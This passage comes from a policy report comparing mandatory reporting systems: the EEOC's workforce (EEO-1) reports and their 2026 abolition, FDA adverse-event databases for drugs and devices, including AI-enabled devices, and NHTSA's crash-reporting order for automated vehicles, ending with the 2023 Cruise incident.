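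The available testimony suggests that the reports guided cases more often than they started them. Chai Feldblum, a former Democratic commissioner, told Bloomberg Government that the EEOC used the reports to guide investigations but cited them less often in litigation. Annette Tyman, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that represents employers, doubted that ending the reports would directly affect enforcement, because the figures are highly aggregated. She thought they might support early allegations but were unlikely to have been the evidence that won a case.

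### The attempt to add pay

Headcounts also don't measure pay, and in 2016 the EEOC decided to collect pay data as well. It called the headcounts Component 1 and the new pay and hours data Component 2. OMB halted the pay collection in 2017 because of the burden on employers. The National Women's Law Center sued, and in 2019 a federal court ordered the EEOC to collect the data for 2017 and 2018. Component 2 had 3,660 fields per location, about 20 times as many as Component 1.

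On 11 September 2019 the EEOC announced plans to stop collecting the pay data because its "unproven utility" did not justify the burden. Filings were not due until 30 September, so the agency reached this view before it had a full set to test.

The EEOC then commissioned a test of the data from the National Academies, which published the findings in *Evaluation of Compensation Data Collected Through the EEO-1 Form* (2023). A panel of economists, statisticians, sociologists, lawyers and employer advisers spent much of its effort on whether intake staff could use the data to assess complaints. The panel compared the filings with other government counts of employers, checked the pay gaps against a census survey of individuals, and then ran the sort of analysis EEOC staff might do, using Silicon Valley technology companies as a trial.

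Many employers were missing from the data. The 2017 file contained 63,623 firms with at least 100 employees, whereas a federal business database had 113,556. The main reason was that the EEOC's master list was incomplete, so the agency had asked only about 65% of eligible firms to report. Most of the firms it asked did respond. Employers could also leave out pay at sites with fewer than 50 staff, and the data included pay for 55% of eligible establishments.

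Some of the data was clearly wrong. One employer reported more than 250 million employees, when the largest in the country has about 1.4 million. Many headcounts were more than nine times those the same employers had given in Component 1 for the same three months of the year. The panel excluded 35% of the establishments' pay data from its trial analysis, which left usable figures for roughly 36% of eligible establishments. The EEOC also renumbered establishments every year, which made them hard to track over time.

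The form's design also made pay differences harder to detect and interpret. Employers sorted staff into 12 pay bands within each of the ten job categories. About 70% of executives fell into the top three bands and about 75% of service workers into the bottom three, so the form could miss a large difference in pay within one band. It left out education and length of service, which can legitimately explain a difference. It measured pay as taxable wages, which exclude employees' contributions to many pension plans.

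The panel still saw some value in the data, which after cleaning gave pay gaps similar to those calculated from individual wage records. The National Academies concluded that the EEOC could use the data to estimate national pay gaps, compare an accused employer with others in the same industry and area, and decide which complaints to look at first. But the EEOC could not use them to determine whether an employer had discriminated, and small workplaces often had too few people in a job category for any comparison.

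The panel also recommended that the EEOC test collecting each worker's pay individually. It expected this to be less work for employers than filling in a grid, because they already hold individual records and send them to other agencies, whereas sorting staff into pay bands is an extra step. It also expected the more detailed data to be more useful. The EEOC had already stopped collecting pay data by then and did not resume.

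### Filing, inspection and publicity

In a 2006 article in *Law & Social Inquiry*, the sociologists Alexandra Kalev and Frank Dobbin used EEO-1 filings to track the share of women and minorities in management at American workplaces over three decades. They compared the effects of lawsuits with those of compliance reviews, in which the OFCCP examines a contractor's practices and can require changes. The reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects. Kalev and Dobbin attributed this to the reviews changing how employers hired and promoted people, whereas lawsuits mainly made discrimination more expensive.

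All these workplaces filed the form, so filing alone cannot explain the differences between them. However, the government did not choose whom to review at random, and the measure of success came from employers' own figures, which they could improve by giving existing staff managerial titles. The result is good evidence that follow-up matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters.

Since 2017 Britain has tested publicity rather than inspection by requiring employers with at least 250 staff to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay, along with a few related figures. The threshold lets economists compare employers just above it with those just below, before and after the law. The economist Jack Blundell estimated in a 2021 paper that the duty narrowed the gap at affected employers by 1.6 percentage points. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, his later paper with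 Emma Duchini, Ştefania Simion and Arthur Turrell, estimated that it closed 19% of the gap. Men's pay grew more slowly, and women's pay did not rise faster.

These estimates deserve more weight than most in this field because the economists measured pay with an official earnings survey instead of the figures employers published. They still give only mixed support for disclosure. The pay gap closed, but disclosure did not raise women's pay, so a government that wanted to raise it would have to count the policy as a partial failure.

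The American reports could hardly have had the same effect as the British ones, because the public could not see them. Inspections did back them up, at least for federal contractors, until the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs lost most of its role in 2025.

### The decision to end the reports

The EEOC voted 2–1 on 21 July 2026 to propose abolishing all six forms. Andrea Lucas, the chair, and Brittany Bull Panuccio voted for the proposal, and Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat, voted against it. At a public hearing in August, 16 of the 22 witnesses opposed the proposal and six supported it, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association.

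The EEOC's main argument was legal. American courts apply their strictest test to government classifications by race, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The EEOC argued that requiring every large employer to sort its staff by race on a form is such a classification, and that it fails the test because most filers face no accusation in a given year. A request to one employer during an investigation is better targeted. The EEOC acknowledged in a footnote that courts had rejected some challenges to government data collection, including one in 2000 over the census, but argued that those cases were different because the form's categories amount to choosing "winners and losers". No court has settled whether a count of this kind is a racial classification in the constitutional sense, and the July proposal itself called the reports only "potentially" unconstitutional.

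Lucas also argued that the reports encourage discrimination, because an employer that sees an imbalance may try to correct it by favouring some groups. She told NPR that after 2020 some companies published their figures and rewarded managers for meeting diversity targets. The proposal cites lawsuits by white men against employers with such programmes. The lawsuits show that employers acted on demographic figures, but the employers might have had those figures without the EEO-1. Jocelyn Frye, president of the National Partnership for Women & Families, replied in a statement published by Equal Rights Advocates that "Collecting data does not cause discrimination".

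The third argument was cost, which the EEOC (2026) put in its press release at almost $275 million a year for employers and almost $4 million for itself. It also said there that the requirement covered more than two million employers, but the estimate in the proposal is 110,000 employers filing 2.2 million reports.

The proposal also miscalculates the cost of the EEO-1. Its 5.24 million hours at the stated wage of $34.87 come to about $183 million, not the $273 million it reports, which would require a wage of about $52. About 98% of the hours come from an assumption that each site of a large employer adds 150 minutes, with no saving for a company that produces hundreds of grids from one payroll system. At $183 million, the average filer would spend about $1,700 a year. The Commission was right to weigh that cost, but it used an inflated figure and had not measured the benefit.

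Savings will also be smaller where states require similar data. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, lists California, Illinois and Minnesota among the states that do.

The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported Kotagal's argument that the agency would now have to use legal processes to obtain figures it used to have on file, which could lengthen investigations and raise costs. Feldblum made a similar point to Fortune (2026) and warned that if employers stop collecting the data for a while, there may be nothing to request. The Commission kept its general rules on preserving personnel records but proposed to remove the ones tied to the reports.

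The two sides disagreed most about where enforcement starts. The Commission thought it normally starts with a complaint, so it saw reports on employers nobody had accused as irrelevant. Its opponents wanted the reports because those employers may be discriminating too. Rejected applicants rarely know who else was turned away, and none had complained in the supermarket case. The Commission's own priorities could also suffer without the forms. Lucas has urged white men to report discrimination, and the forms could have shown her where few of them worked.

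The National Women's Law Center added that the EEOC had shrunk from 2,170 employees to 1,809 in the year to the start of fiscal 2026, so it had a greater need for a way to choose targets. A smaller staff would also have had less time to read the filings.

The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to stop collecting the reports. It may already have stopped in practice, as Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee had accused it of failing to run the 2026 round while the regulation still required one. The mortgage filings survived the same change of government because Congress had ordered them. Title VII only authorises the EEOC to require workforce reports, so two commissioners were enough to end them.

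### Completeness, use, cases and conduct

The best evidence on completeness is poor. The National Academies panel was examining the pay data, but it blamed gaps on the EEOC's list of employers, and the agency could not pursue employers it did not know about. The regulations penalized false statements, but a wrong headcount is hard to spot from an office, and the EEOC had no equivalent of the bank examiners who routinely checked filings against loan files.

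Investigators consulted the reports early, the OFCCP used them to find contractors, and the EEOC shared them with state agencies. Some of those agencies told a court that they relied on the reports to set priorities. People outside government could use only the totals.

At least one case, the supermarket chain's, began with a filing and probably would not have begun otherwise. Yang, who ran the agency, said it was hard to imagine the Bass Pro case without the data. She was well placed to know, but she was also defending the programme. These are only the cases whose origins became public, though two in sixty years would be a poor result if there were no others.

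The hardest question is whether filing changed employers' conduct. Nearly all large employers had to start filing in the same year, soon after discrimination became illegal, so there was no comparable group that was subject to the law but did not have to file. Smaller employers were exempt, so the EEOC has no figures for them. If the reports end, researchers could in principle compare states that still require them with states that do not, but for the second group they would need a survey that does not depend on employers.

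## Drug and medical-device adverse-event databases

Reports about drugs, vaccines and medical devices are mostly incident reports, unlike the periodic mortgage and workforce reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it has been receiving about six million a year across everything it regulates. Some researchers would like to copy parts of this system for general-purpose AI.

### Who must report, and how fast

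A drug manufacturer must report a serious reaction that isn't on the drug's label to the FDA within 15 days of learning about it. It reports other reactions in batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. Doctors and patients can report reactions to the manufacturer or the FDA, but don't have to. Vaccine makers follow similar rules, and since 1986 federal law has also required health workers who give vaccines to report certain listed reactions.

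The device rules also cover hospitals, as FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for urgent action to protect the public | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
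| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |

Manufacturers must report a death or serious injury if the device may have caused or contributed to it, and the malfunction rule also covers near misses. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, so the FDA learns of a near miss in an operating theatre only if someone there reports it voluntarily or tells the manufacturer.

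The FDA depends on manufacturers for nearly all its reports of adverse events involving medical devices. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* reports that health facilities submit about 0.5% of US device reports and voluntary reporters about 0.7%. This is partly because hospitals send most injury reports to the manufacturer, which then has to decide whether to pass them on to the FDA.

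The European Union gives device makers two days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a 2026 comparison of five regulators, describes the FDA's 30-day limit as more realistic for a technical investigation but a possible cause of delay in an emergency.

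The FDA stores each report under standard terms for the product and the reaction. Its staff read some reports individually and use statistical screens on the rest. For drugs, the agency lists possible problems in FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* while it decides how to respond. It may do nothing, change the label, restrict the product or press the maker to withdraw it.

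### The change of database in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is meant to replace seven databases. The old ones cost about $37 million a year to run, and the agency expects to save about $120 million over five years. It also promised to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. Drug and vaccine reports were added first. The FDA planned to add device reports by the end of May, but in July its *MDR Data Files* still described that step as upcoming.

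The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the launch of the new system did not change what companies must submit. The system should therefore make reports easier to search, but it won't make a hospital notice a harm or a manufacturer file sooner. Outsiders will also see raw reports earlier, before anyone has checked whether the product caused the harm.

### Finding a signal with the proportional reporting ratio

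A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a problem worth investigating but does not prove one. *Signal Detection Using Change Point Analysis to Identify Safety Signals*, a study of Japanese reports on stent grafts, describes the usual way to look for one. An analyst picks a drug and a reaction, sorts all the reports into a two-by-two table, and compares the share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction with the share among all other reports.

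Suppose a database holds 500 reports on one drug, of which 20 mention liver injury. The numbers are invented.

| | Liver injury | Other reactions | All reports | Share with liver injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 480 | 500 | 4% |
| All other drugs | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

(20 ÷ 500) ÷ (500 ÷ 50,000) = 4% ÷ 1% = 4

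A widely used rule of thumb that British drug regulators published in 2001 treats a drug-event pair as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from chance, gives at least 4. Here the chi-squared value is about 44. The drug has 20 reports of liver injury, and would have about five if its reports mentioned liver injury only as often as the database as a whole.

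The calculation counts reports rather than patients, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury four times as likely. If doctors reported every case, 20 reports would mean a risk of one in 500 among 10,000 users and one in 500,000 among 10 million. The ratio would be 4 either way.

The ratio can also change when the rate of liver injury does not. If a news story prompts 500 patients to report headaches, the drug has 1,000 reports, the share with liver injury falls to 2%, and the ratio drops to 2. If the FDA warns doctors about liver injury and they send in 40 more cases that they would otherwise not have reported, the ratio rises to about 11. The ratio also depends on which drugs are in the comparison group. Suppose 400 of the 500 liver reports on other drugs concern one product known for liver injury, which has 2,000 reports in all. Leaving that product out raises the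 ratio from 4 to about 19.

Device reports have the same limitation. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* analysed reports on catheters that treat irregular heartbeats, and warned that its percentages could not be used to compare the catheters' risks because the FDA's database does not record the number of procedures. A high share of one catheter's reports mentioned strokes, but it had only 403 reports and had not been on sale for long.

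The ratio is useful for deciding what to investigate first. Like the workforce screen, it will flag many cases by chance, so someone still has to read the underlying reports and then test the suspicion with trials or medical records.

### The rotavirus vaccine

The best-known success of American adverse-event reporting is the withdrawal of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. By July 1999 the national vaccine database held 15 reports of intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. That month the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine, and its maker, Wyeth, withdrew it in October.

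Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the CDC estimated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the blockage within a week of a dose by chance. Of the 15 reported cases, 12 began within a week of a dose, and 13 followed a first dose. Because doctors report only some of the cases they see, the 12 reports suggested that the true number was well above what chance would produce. Officials also had reason for suspicion from trials before licensing, in which five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed the blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 others, though the difference was too small to prove anything.

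The CDC then tested the suspicion. Trudy Murphy and colleagues compared infants who had had the blockage with similar infants who had not, and reported in 2001 that the risk was more than 20 times higher in the two weeks or so after the first dose. They estimated roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated. The reports prompted this investigation within a year of the licence, but did not themselves establish the risk.

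### Rofecoxib

The system did much worse with rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. In a trial published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. In September 2004 Merck withdrew rofecoxib after a trial showed about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues also found a higher risk in the medical records of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider.

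A hypothetical example shows why individual reports were unlikely to settle the matter. Suppose a million older people take a painkiller, and 10,000 of them would have a heart attack within a year without it. If the drug raises the risk by 40%, 14,000 will have one. A doctor who treats one of these patients sees a common illness in someone of the usual age, and 10 times out of 14 the painkiller did not cause it. Few doctors would think to report it, and even if they all did, the reports could not separate the 4,000 extra heart attacks from the 10,000 that would have happened anyway.

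Adverse-event reports are good for detecting harms like intussusception, because it is rare and the cases came soon after a dose that parents and doctors remembered. To detect that a product makes a common illness more common, researchers need to compare people who used it with people who did not.

### How many warnings and withdrawals rest on reports

In a 2013 paper, Lester and colleagues, a team that included FDA staff, examined the evidence for the agency's safety-related changes to drug labels in 2010. Adverse-event reports were the most common source, supporting just over half of the changes, followed by clinical trials, at about one in six.

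In 2016, Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson studied 462 medicines that regulators or manufacturers in various countries had withdrawn because of adverse reactions between 1953 and 2013. For about seven in ten, the evidence for withdrawal was individual case reports.

These shares are much higher than anything in the record of the mortgage or workforce data, but Onakpoya and colleagues counted case reports of every kind, including letters to medical journals, so their figure does not measure what mandatory reporting contributed. Doctors were writing such letters before the law required manufacturers to report anything. The first withdrawal came a median of six years after the first report of a reaction. Fewer than one in ten of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, so regulators with access to much the same reports often disagreed about what to do.

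### Reports that never arrive, or arrive late

In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared the number of adverse drug reactions reported with the number found by other means, such as searching hospital records. In the median study, 94% of reactions were not reported to the authorities, and the figure was above 80% in most of the studies. Several of the general-practice studies found that doctors reported serious reactions more often than minor ones but still left most serious ones unreported.

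The review mainly measured reporting by doctors, which is usually voluntary, and not by manufacturers. But a manufacturer's mandatory reporting depends on other people voluntarily telling it about reactions. Even a company that reported every reaction it heard about would therefore give the FDA only a small fraction of the cases. Multiplying the reports by 17 would not reliably recover the true number, because the fraction reported varies between products and over time.

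Manufacturers also file late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 study in *The BMJ* of more than 4.4 million device reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. The researchers compared the date each company said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

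| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The headline figure of over 1.2 million reports not submitted by the deadline includes reports with no usable date, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of all reports with valid dates, were definitely late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on the lowest-risk devices.

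Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so inspectors could do a lot by visiting three companies. But the study may understate the problem. The trade publication MedTech Dive noted that the FDA's database does not mark which reports were due within five working days, so the study counted an urgent report filed on day 29 as on time. The study also accepted the companies' dates without checking them and could not include events that they never reported.

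### Device reports the public could not see

From 1997 to June 2019, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let some device makers keep most of their reports out of the agency's public database. A company with an exemption could send the FDA a spreadsheet of injuries and malfunctions every quarter, half-year or year instead of filing a separate report for each one. It still had to report deaths individually.

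The programme began as a sensible way to handle repetitive reports. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, says about 15 staff had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so alike that the work was "mind-numbing". A spreadsheet let them look for new problems and sudden increases. At first only a few devices were exempt, and the FDA published the list. By 2019 about 100 devices had been exempted, the list was no longer public, and Robert Califf, who had run the agency until 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

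In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation, searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. A consultant to device makers told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors the short public list as evidence that a product was safe.

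The FDA had the stapler reports all along. S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official, counted more than 5,100 in the first 28 months of the exemption and published her concerns in a surgical journal in 2004. The agency maintained that the programme helped it review reports efficiently and did not stop it from acting. But it began a review of stapler safety only after KFF Health News published its investigation in 2019. It released 5.7 million of the hidden reports that June and put the devices under tighter regulation in 2021. The duty to report had worked in that manufacturers filed their reports, but the FDA's use of those reports changed once outsiders could read them.

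In November 2026, David Kenner of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported on a new study in *The BMJ* (*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*). It found that the FDA had continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it never made public. In 57% of these reports, the company had not identified any problem with the device or its use. Another 11% listed one event when they covered more, which hid nearly 12,000 events. That is few compared with the two million or more device reports the FDA receives each year, but it could matter a lot for the devices involved.

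### Reports on AI-enabled devices

Makers of medical devices that use machine learning report harms under the same rules as makers of pumps and hip implants. Their reports matter because few of these devices go through much testing on patients first. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025, researchers had evaluated only three for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

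Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked for reports on 823 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and found 943. The FDA's device files grew by nearly 17 million records over the same years. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounted for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. The article states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this conflicts with its own table, in which the four largest product categories hold 776 reports, or 82%.

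The two products that dominate the reports are not necessarily the worst. Babic and colleagues point out that their makers may simply be more diligent about reporting, and nobody can tell without knowing how often people use each device. Many of the glucose monitor reports concerned user errors, such as using an expired test strip. A system that sends patients' heart readings to hospital staff had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

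The reports were also less complete than those on other devices. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for devices generally, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None included the location of the event. Two of the 943 reports recorded a death, and in both cases the family had either told the company that the device was not involved or given no sign that it was.

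More complete reports would not solve the main problem, which is the rule for when a report is required. Manufacturers must report malfunctions that could kill or seriously injure a patient, but many faults in AI devices do not show up in any one patient. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that may not be a malfunction, because about one in five patients given an accurate 80% estimate will be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high. Finding that error requires comparing predictions with outcomes for the whole group.

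Drift is hard to report for the same reason. A device's accuracy can decline because its patients change, for example when a hospital uses it on older people than those in its training data, or because the link between symptoms and disease changes. In either case the device still runs as its maker built it, and the failure can't be tied to a single day or patient.

A database can hide a device's poor performance on some groups even when it contains every error. In an invented example, 1,000 people with a disease use a diagnostic device, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The device misses 8% of cases in group A (72 people) and 30% in group B (30 people). Its overall detection rate of about 90% doesn't show this difference. If the manufacturer reported every missed case, the database would hold more reports from group A, and a reader might conclude that group A had the bigger problem.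 The FDA's files have fields for a patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity, but none for the number of patients in each group who used the device.

Adverse-event databases can miss AI programs that are useless, because uselessness is not a reportable event and doctors may just ignore the program. Reports about AI devices are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study covering several countries, found that the databases had no codes for AI devices, so the researchers had to sort many of the reports by hand.

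Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update if the training data or conditions of use have changed significantly, along with checks of whether the device treats similar patients alike. They also suggest assessing performance separately for different groups of patients. In effect, this would add periodic outcome reports to the incident reports. Outcome reports suit the faults they describe but would be harder to produce, because a manufacturer can count its device's predictions, but often only the hospital knows which patients turned out to be ill.

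### Drug and device reports against the four questions

The reports are far from complete, and probably less complete than the mortgage filings. They often misstate what happened, and sometimes when it happened. For devices, the FDA itself made the reports less complete by granting the exemptions.

People use the reports heavily. FDA staff screen them, and outside researchers have analysed the public ones closely enough to find most of the faults described here. The hidden stapler reports are an exception, because for years hardly anyone outside the agency knew they existed.

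Adverse-event reports have also prompted safety investigations that would probably have started later without them. For the rotavirus vaccine, the dates from the first reports to the withdrawal are on record, and the early trials had been too small to settle whether it caused the reported harm. The share of label changes based on reports suggests that the vaccine was not an isolated case. It is less clear how much this depends on mandatory reporting, since reports usually begin with a doctor or patient who chose to speak up, but the law does prevent manufacturers from withholding the complaints they receive.

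It is much harder to establish whether mandatory reporting leads manufacturers to make safer products. As with the workforce reports, there is no obvious comparison group, and filings are a poor measure of conduct. Medtronic, the parent company of a leading stapler maker, reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended, although the staples had probably changed very little.

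## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Faults in automated vehicles often cause crashes, which can be reported individually, whereas many faults in AI medical devices never show up as a single reportable event. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required companies to report these crashes. This is the longest-running federal reporting requirement written specifically for AI-driven systems, although California has required crash reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014.

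### Which crashes companies must report

The duty to report crashes comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which the agency issued under its general power to demand information about vehicle safety. The order applies only to the companies on an attached list, which named 106 in 2026. The version now in force is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

The order covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which can steer, accelerate and brake but need the driver to pay attention throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Without that margin, a company could leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

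| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage | Report the next month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone | No report |

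The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice means any information from any source, verified or not, including a press report or a lawsuit. NHTSA wants allegations early because evidence disappears. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

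NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies can ask it to withhold the three fields an outsider would most want: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three more deaths found in the filings and question how much the public can learn from redacted records.

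### How the order changed in 2025

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the agency dropped these deadlines. Companies had to keep staff on call at weekends, even though NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about noteworthy crashes.

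The amendment ended the reporting requirement for some crashes, including Level 2 crashes whose only reportable result was a tow, and many minor scrapes in which another driver hit a stationary automated car. If several companies know about the same crash, usually only one now has to report it. Companies also no longer have to file a signed monthly report when they have had no crashes. This saves work, but a month without a report could now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it forgot to file.

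NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year under the new rules. It assumes that an analyst will spend 15 minutes on three-quarters of them and two hours on each of the rest, for a total of 6,582 hours, or three or four full-time staff. Companies will spend about $2.4 million a year on filing. Both the staff hours and the filing costs are far smaller than those for the workforce reports.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. Most of the 14 comments it had received supported an extension, including Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected requests to collect mileage and near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also rejected a proposal to drop Level 2 systems, since reports on those systems had informed numerous investigations.

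The order lasts three years from its issue in April 2025, so the reporting duty will end in 2028 unless NHTSA acts. The agency plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder to drop, but what happened to the workforce reports suggests it would be only slightly harder.

### From a report to a recall

When NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) opens a case, it publishes a summary, called an ODI Resume, that states what prompted the investigation. The mortgage and workforce regulators either kept no such record or did not publish it. The table lists eight prominent investigations. NHTSA does not seem to have published a full count.

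| Opened | Company and problem | What NHTSA cited at the start |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Cruise: sudden hard braking | Crash reports under the order |
| October 2023 | Cruise: behaviour near pedestrians | Two crash reports and two public reports |
| May 2024 | Waymo: hitting gates, chains and parked cars, and possible traffic violations | 17 crashes reported under the order and five other incidents from public sources |
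| October 2024 | Tesla: crashes in poor visibility | Four crash reports |
| October 2025 | Tesla: running red lights and driving in the wrong lane | Owners' complaints, crash reports and press reports |
| October 2025 | Waymo: passing a stopped school bus | One press report |
| January 2026 | Waymo: striking a child near a school | One crash report |
| May 2026 | Avride: unsafe lane changes and failure to avoid obstacles | 16 crashes reported under the order |

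Seven of the eight cite reports filed under the order, and four cite nothing else. The clearest success is the case of Avride, which runs some of its cars on Uber's ride-hailing service in Dallas. The *ODI Resume* (2026) reports that investigators watched video of every reported crash and saw cars changing lanes into other vehicles and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes caused only one minor injury, so individually they would probably have attracted little attention. In August 2026, three and a half months after NHTSA opened the case, Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the recall record mentions the investigation.

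In the Cruise braking case, the reports led investigators to much more evidence. Ten crashes, four of them with injuries, had been reported under the order. NHTSA asked Cruise and five other operators for data, and the *ODI Resume* (2024) records 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise's cars. Some of that braking was probably justified, since the count included any braking above a set force. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that Cruise disagreed that a recall was necessary but recalled nearly 1,200 cars to end the investigation.

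The order's contribution to the case of the child is less certain. The *ODI Resume* (2026) says an order report prompted the case, but Waymo had told NHTSA about the crash on the day it happened, 23 January. The formal report arrived on 28 January, the day NHTSA opened the case. Waymo might have called without the order, or it might have called because it knew it would soon have to file.

The order does not cover dangerous driving without an impact. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus while children were getting off. Nobody was hit, so Waymo did not have to report it, and NHTSA learned of it from the press. The *ODI Resume* (2025) concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Waymo recalled the software that December. Owners' complaints provided this missing information in the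 Tesla traffic case, for which Carrier Management (2025) counted 58 reports, 14 of them about crashes. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 44 complaints.

The crash order is weaker on near misses than the rule for medical device makers, who must report malfunctions that could have killed someone. This gap will matter more as robotaxis spread. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The order does not require a report when a car blocks a fire engine but no crash occurs.

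NHTSA started investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after identifying 11 crashes since 2018 at scenes with emergency vehicles. The investigation led to the largest recall of a driver-assistance system, covering more than two million cars, in December 2023. Reports filed under the agency's crash-reporting order added crashes to the case while it was open, but the agency had found the pattern without them.

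### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. It belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, but two of its reports left out the dragging, even though the order requires details of what happens after a crash. An official who read only those reports would have learned that a human driver caused the accident and that the robotaxi could not avoid the woman. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the car's video, which it had requested from Cruise.

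On 16 October NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved near pedestrians. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that the department had learned of it from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said that with the new version, the car in the crash would have stayed where it was after the impact.

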